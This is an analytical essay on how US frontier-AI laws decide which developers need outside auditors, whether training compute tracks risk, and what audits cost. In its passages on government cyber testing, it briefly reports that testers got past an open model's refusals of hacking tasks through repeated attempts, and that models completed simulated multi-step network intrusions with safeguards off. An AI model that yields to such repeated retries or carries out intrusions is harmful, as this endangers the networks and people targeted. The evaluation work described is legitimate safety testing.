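Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The budget test avoids the gap in the FRONTIER Act by covering companies that spend heavily but have no customers. Because the revenue test counts only revenue from AI, and not from advertising or shopping, a rich company with a small AI business would usually be exempt.

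Anthropic (2026) proposes the same duties for all covered developers. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, work with the company's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's assessment of each risk. METR's review of Anthropic's own report in early 2026 was similar.

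The compute figure is a tenth of the one in American state law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. The 2026 framework adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026),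 he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, a tenth as much as one of 10^26, and the price is falling. Many start-ups could afford that, so Sacks is right that the compute test will exclude fewer and fewer companies. But to be covered by the June framework, a start-up would also need $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of yearly research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the bill to be the framework's ideas in legislative form. If the bill keeps the revenue or spending requirement, the claim that it would cover "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. It could still cover some companies well behind the frontier, such as a successful seller of AI software that also trains a middling model.

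Supporters of regulation had almost the opposite complaint. Evaluators would have to register with the Department of Commerce but would not need a licence, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The June framework had suggested licensing evaluators, and even assigning highly rated ones to companies at random.

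Bullock still thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he praised the draft's provisions on the continuous employment of auditors and their access to information. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that the company was preparing proposals on requirements for evaluators and still considering how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

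The draft's best-known numbers, 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, are the amount of potential harm required before the government can ask a court to block a model. They don't measure the developer's size. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

### Auditors by agreement

The White House has got companies to accept outside auditors without defining any measure of size. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

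An agreement between named companies has no size threshold, so nobody has to measure size and no company can avoid the agreement by staying just below a limit. But it doesn't cover developers that haven't signed, however powerful their models, and a company can withdraw without breaking a law.

### Whether to regulate companies or models

The choice of measure reflects a disagreement about what the law should regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, whatever the size of a particular model.

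One of their reasons is technical. The number of operations in a training run indicates less than it used to about what the finished system can do, because so much improvement now comes after pre-training. It is also becoming harder to tell where one model ends and the next begins. A company's yearly spending covers all of this work, so no one has to decide which computing belongs to which model.

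Their other main reason is that some dangers come from failures of the organisation. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or fail to protect its research secrets from spies, and a rule that applies when a model is released may come too late to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation, where supervisors examine a bank as a whole as well as the products it sells. They accept that a smaller company might build something dangerous, and that rules for particular models may still have a place.

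The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, advised in June 2025 against thresholds based on generic traits of the developer, such as headcount. These measures are simple but do not fit the AI industry well, because a young company with few employees may build one of the most influential models, while a huge company from another industry may only be experimenting. The report favored combining several kinds of measure.

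The two positions are closer than they look, because the California experts were criticising generic measures and Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a specific one. A retailer with vast revenue may have a trivial AI programme, but a company that spends $10 billion on developing AI must have a serious one. The criticism therefore applies fully to the revenue tests in state law and much less to the FRONTIER Act's spending test. A spending test can still miss companies that copy a leader's methods or distil its model, since they can get similar results for far less money.

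In comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI defended compute as an "excellent initial filter" and suggested judging any definition by how well it tracks risk, resists evasion, remains clear and can be updated. Revenue does best on clarity, because companies already keep accounts of it, and worst on tracking risk. AI spending tracks risk better, but what to include in it is more open to dispute. The FRONTIER Act's rule that thresholds can only rise makes them harder to update, whichever measure is used.

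Company size can also be measured by number of users. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million average monthly users in the United States, counting those of affiliates. The number of users is a reasonable sign of how many people a faulty product could affect, but it doesn't reflect the effects of a model that a company keeps for itself, which is one of the cases that made Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate companies.

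### Why training cost lost ground

No legislature has fully explained why training cost dropped out, but several reasons are fairly clear. The simplest is that legislatures copied one another. New York adopted the revenue line to bring its act closer to California's, so these two of the three state laws are not independent judgements that revenue is the better measure. A common definition is very useful to a company working in several states, even if it is not the best one. Federal drafters also borrowed from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June discussion draft closely tracked the states' frontier laws.

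There was also a political reason to use revenue. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that it would hurt start-ups. A $500 million revenue threshold addresses that concern better than a $100 million training-cost threshold, since a start-up can raise $100 million from investors before it sells anything. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act offer the same reassurance when they say their bill is for a handful of companies.

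Revenue and total spending are also easier to establish than the cost of one run, which depends on prices, methods and how failed experiments are counted. A company cannot lower its yearly total by moving work from the final run into earlier research. Because final runs are a minority of research computing, a law based on them would leave out most of what developers spend.

The duties also changed. SB 1047 largely covered what a developer had to do before training or releasing a particular model. Later rules require a company to maintain a safety framework, protect its weights, control internal use and let auditors check whether it does so. A company's size is a more natural basis for these duties.

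Every American law or bill that adds a revenue or spending test keeps compute as the first test. Legislators use compute to decide whether a company builds frontier models, and revenue or spending to decide how much to require of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, two developers with identical models can face very different examinations because one has spent ten times as much as the other over three years.

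## Whether more expensive models are more dangerous

The premise that risk rises with training cost can mean three things. It can mean that the most expensive models are the first to pose new dangers, before anyone can build the same abilities cheaply. It can mean that any model above a given cost is dangerous. Or it can mean that risk rises in proportion to cost among the models a rule covers, so that a model costing ten times as much needs roughly ten times the auditing. The evidence for these claims is very uneven, and nearly all of it concerns what models can do, because abilities are much easier to test than harm.

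### What more compute buys

Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's average error will fall if they train it with more compute. They base these predictions on scaling laws, which are patterns in past training runs and may not continue. Each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring a similar improvement, so each further improvement of that size costs ten times as much as the one before.

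Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For models built by the same method, they use this formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's ability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Multiplying compute by ten adds 2.3 to ln(F) and therefore about 0.39 to the model's ability.

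At $2 per chip-hour, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the cost of a run from about $16 million to $160 million. The extra $144 million buys a little over a third of the difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Closing the gap with compute alone would take about 500 times GPT-4's compute, more than twenty times as much as the largest known run used. Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that conversion, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long.

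These numbers are rough. They rely on only four models from each Llama generation, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models, for instance, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involved images. A model could therefore be unusually good at one dangerous task but have an ordinary overall score.

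### The case for compute as a sign of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that more compute lowers a model's error, which tends to give it more abilities, and that these bring more risk because a model that can find security flaws, for example, is useful to attackers as well as defenders. They add that more capable models attract more users, who rely on them for more important things, so a failure does more damage.

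They add that developers can measure compute early, that outsiders can check it, and that it is hard to manipulate. A developer might tune a model to change its score on a particular benchmark, but cutting training compute without changing methods produces a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and concede that each step connecting the two holds only loosely. Some abilities get worse as models grow, at least for a while. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, and they say there is too little data to tell whether this outweighs the added danger.

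Three imperfect links between compute and risk can combine into a weak correlation. If, for illustration, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler accordingly want compute used to identify the models that deserve a closer look, but generally not to decide which precautions those models need. Setting the depth of an audit by training cost requires a much stronger link to risk than such screening does.

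Their recommendation to count only pre-training is now dated. They made it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and developers have since put far more effort into the work after pre-training.

### Hooker's critique

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". At the time, Sara Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the evidence to policymakers. Developers can improve a model without much more compute by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. Small models had also outperformed large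 ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute. By the 6PD formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23. The comparisons also pair older large models with newer small ones, so they are better evidence of improving methods than of wasted compute.

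Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay gave too little attention to the limited role that compute thresholds play in actual laws. Researchers still disagree about these thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one group that defends them, another that rejects them, and a third that would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

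### How fast an ability gets cheaper

The improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, though better data accounts for much of it. Researchers measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year, but more recent estimates are higher.

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues measured a rate of about sixfold a year. They used their formula to remove the part of each model's ability that came from compute, then measured how fast the remainder had grown among leading models. The result depends heavily on k and could plausibly be anywhere from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead tracked the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The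 weighted average was sixtyfold a year and the median was sixteenfold. In early 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess includes post-training, which the measurements capture poorly.

Even the sixfold rate matters a lot for a rule based on money, because chips also get cheaper. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, the cost of training a model with a given ability falls about ninefold a year. An ability that costs $160 million to train would cost $18 million a year later and $2 million the year after that. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the end point of this trend, when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and rules based on compute no longer work.

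But the companies that spend most can use better methods too, so the leaders move to a new frontier while followers catch up with the old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the biggest improvements may help large runs more than small ones. It compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and data, made up 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023.

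This is a partial answer at best. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger. Both improvements are also public, so a small developer starting today can use them for free.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Models trained with more compute usually score higher, but a change of method reversed that ranking at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August, than GPT-4.5, released in February. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With unchanged methods, a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times as much compute.

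Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Developers used to put about a hundred times as much compute into pre-training as into post-training. From late 2024, new ways of training models to reason made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match what had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. At those costs, a $100 million threshold would cover the older model and exempt an equally capable new one. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under competitive pressure to release something.

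The comparison is much stronger evidence against training cost as a measure of danger than against development spending. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Its reasons are that OpenAI's R&D computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that final training runs are a small part of such budgets.

The reversal may also have been temporary. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Post-training was attractive while chips were scarce because it took little compute, but that compute was growing so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon no longer be small. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take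 more training compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast is reasonable, but a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training cost in August 2025 would have put the company's best model below its predecessor.

### Distillation and open models

A developer can also reach an ability cheaply by training a model to imitate one that already has it, which somebody else paid much more to train. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

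Open models, whose weights are public, give some idea of how quickly abilities spread. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the strongest open model was GLM-5.2, released that June. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures.

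Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, would probably not need an auditor under the FRONTIER Act based on its research spending in the year to June 2025. Its budget has probably grown since.

Even with a lag of only months, closed models reach new abilities first, and defenders get some time to prepare. AISI tested only hacking, and it warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The lag also measures time, and an open model can be expensive to train, so a short lag is weaker evidence against a link between training cost and danger than a comparison of budgets would be.

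### Computing spent when a model is used

Training cost leaves out the computing a model uses each time it works on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how much text leading models could process per hacking task, without retraining them. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, the best had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

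Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that, because of gains like these, training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Software that gives a model tools and memory also contributes, as does compression that fits capable models onto ordinary computers. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be below both the European and the American thresholds, which do not count the compute used to run a model. The hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, though, and will not be possible for every ability.

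Toby Ord raised the same problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) but noted that returns level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computing. A model of GPT-4's level might waste most of it if given 100,000 times the usual amount. Consistent with this, AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and that every model levelled off early on a healthcare benchmark. The gains seem greatest where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking.

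The computing power used to run a model therefore appears to widen the best models' lead in these fields. This supports examining frontier models, but it supports basing audits on training cost only if the best models are also the most expensive to train. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen.

### Small models for biology

A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a harmful molecule even if it could not answer a simple question in English. President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for such models. A training run of that size costs about $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour, less than the cheapest level 1 audit.

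The lower threshold was a precaution taken in 2023 and does not prove that models of that size are dangerous. Producing a working pathogen also takes much more than designing one on a computer. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave specialised models partly to other rules. Their position is reasonable for a law about general-purpose models, but it is incompatible with a general claim that cheap models are safe.

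AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether general-purpose coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, people will be able to use expensive general models to make cheap specialised ones.

### Whether the costliest models reach new dangers first

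A model can gain a dangerous ability without its developer intending it. AISI thinks that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company that pays for the best general model will often also get the one best at cyberattacks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new risks would probably appear in them first.

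More expensive models are not always more capable. GPT-4.5 was more expensive than GPT-5 but less capable. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year.

The cyberattack tests of 2026 support a looser version of the claim. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a much harder test, Zero Energy, in every uninterrupted run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it.

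None of this isolates the effect of training cost. The newer models may have had more compute, better algorithms, better data or more post-training, and the tests cannot separate these causes. Researchers could do so by testing a family of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. The two successful Astra models also differed in efficiency. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement could have come from any of the same causes.

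Zero Energy was in some ways easier than a real company's network, because no security team was watching and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expected open models to have similar abilities during 2027.

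New dangers from general-purpose models will probably appear first at the few companies that spend the most on development, though not necessarily in the single most expensive training run. Specialised biological models remain an exception.

### Whether every model above a given cost is dangerous

GPT-4 is a counterexample at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its training took about twice that much compute, yet Transformer's article treated it as known that the model could not design a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler accept that the risk from any particular amount of compute is very uncertain.

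The number of covered models will also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Many will presumably be well behind the frontier, with abilities that are already widely available. Such a model may still be dangerous, but it adds little to what people can already do.

Better methods, by contrast, let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023. The same threshold can therefore cover harmless models in one year and more worrying ones a few years later.

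A lower threshold would not solve the problem. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that people could run several kinds of harmful campaign with models that need little compute. The compute for one academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop this would also disrupt protein research, spam filtering and customer call transcription.

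*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that covering harmless models matters little when the duty is light. If a developer only has to register, the worst result is unnecessary paperwork. Training cost and compute may also be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well. This is a good argument for a light duty above a threshold, but not for a demanding audit of all of those 165 models.

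### Whether risk rises in step with cost

There is little evidence for this claim and some reason to doubt it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, raising the cost of a training run from $16 million to $160 million adds 0.39 to a model's ability, and raising it from $160 million to $1.6 billion adds another 0.39. If risk rose evenly with ability, each step would add the same amount of risk, but an audit budget fixed at 0.1% of training cost would grow tenfold.

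Risk may not rise evenly with ability either. A model that cannot get through a network's defences poses little threat to it, while a somewhat better model may succeed every time, as happened with Zero Energy. Risk could stay nearly flat over a wide range of training costs and then jump. In that case, the auditors' work should increase sharply around the jump, but they cannot tell from a training budget where the jump is.

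Harm also depends on how widely people use a model. A cheaply trained model may be built into thousands of products and reach far more people than an expensive one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes compute as a limited predictor of risk, partly because it leaves out how models are distributed and adopted. Low running costs can also make misuse cheaper. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

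A model's safeguards can matter as much as its ability. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, and Mathur quotes AISI's warning that real attackers would also have to get into a network and avoid or outpace its security team. A company that runs its own closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts.

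An open model that cost $5 million to train could therefore be more dangerous than an equally capable closed model that cost $500 million. A proportional schedule would give the closed model a hundred times the auditing.

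## Whether audit costs are small for those who spend most

The second premise is that a developer's ability to bear an audit rises with training cost. Even if an expensive model is no more dangerous than a cheap one, its developer can usually pay for an audit more easily. The premise holds well for the largest developers, at least financially, but is much weaker for the smallest developers that some proposals would cover.

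### An estimate from 2023

In December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, The Future Society estimated the cost of the strictest duties then under discussion. These came from an article in the European Parliament's draft that would have required developers to test their models with independent experts, document the results and run a quality management system. The estimate excluded work that developers were already doing and had three components.

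The Future Society estimated that internal evaluations would cost €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. This would pay for five extra full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries: three legal and operations officers on €200,000 a year each, and two researchers on about €425,000 each who would attack the model to find its weaknesses. The Future Society assumed that this work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute, because more capable models are harder to predict. The estimated cost therefore rises to €644,000 at 10^26 FLOP.

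The Future Society estimated that external evaluations would cost €101,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It assumed that outside experts would work for ten days at $3,000 a day, that the evaluating organisation would charge €30,000 for its other costs, and that the developer would assign one and a half of its staff to help for a month. It also included a 10% chance that the model would fail and need a second evaluation. At 10^26 FLOP, it assumed three months of evaluation and a 90% chance of a repeat, which raised the cost to €410,000.

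Technical documentation and the quality management system cost €360,000 at every size, a figure from the European Commission's 2021 study of what the AI Act would cost makers of high-risk systems.

Together the components cost about €824,000 at 10^24 FLOP, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build such a model, and €1.41 million at 10^26 FLOP, or 0.07%. The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended binding duties from 10^24 FLOP that were stricter than those the negotiators were considering. It was arguing for regulation, but some of its assumptions raised its cost estimates. For instance, it used San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times those in the EU.

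Other assumptions in The Future Society's estimate were too low for a full audit. It priced a short test of a model, with most of the money spent on the developer's own staff and paperwork. The outside evaluators would receive only about €58,000 for one attempt on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and €113,000 at 10^26. A level 1 audit, the lightest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, costs about $300,000.

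### Why the percentage depends on what it is a percentage of

Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the compliance cost in this estimate rises 1.7-fold while the investment rises 33-fold. Most of the cost is therefore fixed, and it is largest relative to investment for the smallest developer the rule covers.

The 1.34% for that developer also depends on a very large estimate of its investment. The Future Society took a labour cost of €41.4 million for GPT-4 from OpenAI's staff costs and used it for models of every size, so labour makes up about two-thirds of the €61 million investment at 10^24 FLOP. A company training a model that small would probably employ far fewer people than OpenAI did. Without any labour costs, the compliance cost would be about 4% of the investment.

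The burden looks even heavier when compared with the cost of renting chips for the final run, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. The table treats a euro as equal to a dollar. A euro was worth about 8% more in late 2023, but this difference is too small to affect the comparison.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Investment | Share of investment | Rental cost of the run | Share of rental cost |
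|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.82 million | 61 million | 1.34% | 1.6 million | 51% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.98 million | 234 million | 0.42% | 16 million | 6% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.41 million | 1,993 million | 0.07% | 160 million | 0.9% |

For the developers who spend most on training, compliance is cheap by either measure. For those who spend least, it is either a minor expense or about half the cost of the training run, depending on the measure. The rental figures understate what a developer can afford because they leave out experiments and staff. If final runs take 10% to 23% of research computing, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a developer with a $1.6 million run spends about $7 million to $16 million on computing in total, and compliance would add 5% to 12% to that. This would be a noticeable expense for a start-up, but it might be able to afford it.

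The Future Society's recommendation thus went furthest where it had the weakest evidence. It could identify only six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023, all well funded. Many more companies can afford a $1.6 million run today.

### What evaluations and audits cost now

Evaluations need more computing than they did in 2023 because testers now give models long tasks to carry out as agents. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on shared tests, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once.

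One attempt is not enough to show that an agent is reliable. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single try to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries. Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model, which is 0.2% of the cost of a $16 million training run and 2% of a $1.6 million one. Testers can shrink a benchmark of simple questions a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agents the best methods achieve only a two- to 3.5-fold reduction.

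The price of a test depends mostly on the test and on how much the model computes during it. The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems such as fluids and exploding stars, is an extreme case. Training one such model can take 12 hours on an H100 chip, while evaluating a new design across the whole benchmark takes 960 hours. Audit laws don't cover these models, but the example shows that testing a small model can cost far more than training it.

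For general-purpose models, people usually cost more than computing, as they did with AISI's Zero Energy network. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, which overstates what each one costs because it also covers computing, other staff and all other expenses. At that rate, five specialists working for six months would cost at most £1.65 million.

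Specialised materials can be expensive too. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to test whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost about as much as The Future Society's total estimate for a small model.

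Auditors' budgets are a poor guide to the price of an audit, though they show that the field is growing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, a non-profit that designs auditing standards, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. That is over $900,000 each, though the money may have to last several years. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but makes significant free use of their models, so neither its budget nor its clients' accounts show what its reviews would cost on the open market.

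There appears to be no official estimate of what audits would cost under the FRONTIER Act or Illinois's SB 315, and New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't require an outside audit. The best figures are still the rough estimates for the assurance levels, which reach several million dollars a year for the highest level.

The largest developers could easily pay even the higher sums. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on computing for purposes other than serving customers. A $5 million audit would be about 0.04% of that, and a $100 million audit would be less than 1%. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of twenty and such a company could still easily pay for an audit.

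An audit fee that is small for the developer may be large for the auditor. A payment of $1.5 million would have equalled 11% of METR's contributions in 2024, a share that could count as a threat to an auditor's independence in other industries. The Illinois law lets developers pay their auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but auditors still have a reason to please a client who might hire them again. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company, and CNBC quotes it as saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

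### The cost of delay

A delay can cost a large developer far more than the auditor's fee. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year. A 30-day wait would postpone about $80 million of sales, although the loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for the previous model. The company would also lose part of its lead. In AISI's hacking tests, open models matched the best closed ones after four to seven months, so a month's wait would use up a seventh to a quarter of that lead.

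The losses from a delay grow with a company's sales, so a developer that can easily pay an auditor may still find the delay very expensive. A start-up would lose less money but might run out of cash while it waited.

Many audits need not delay a release. The yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law aren't tied to releases, and METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report when Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale. Pre-release testing can cause delays. The US government's voluntary framework, drawn up in the summer of 2026, gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release, as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model then, which could slow research as well as sales.

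Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators would rather test models during training. That would probably also shorten the wait after training, but auditors would have to be available for months.

### Too few auditors

More money cannot quickly increase the number of experienced auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff. METR still had fewer than 50 staff in October, according to CNBC.

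Demand for auditors is rising suddenly, with six companies having agreed to hire them by the end of 2026. If each company needed ten specialists and the field had 300, together they would need a fifth of those specialists. Irwin reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) that a proposal in Massachusetts would go much further, requiring a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. A level 2 audit takes months at least, so a company audited at that level every four months would be under audit almost continuously.

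Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels by drawing on academic researchers, but not yet at the highest. Firms that check ordinary computer security could do some of the work. They are numerous and experienced, although few know how to protect model weights. Legal risk could reduce the supply of auditors, because they have far less money than their clients and may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of being sued.

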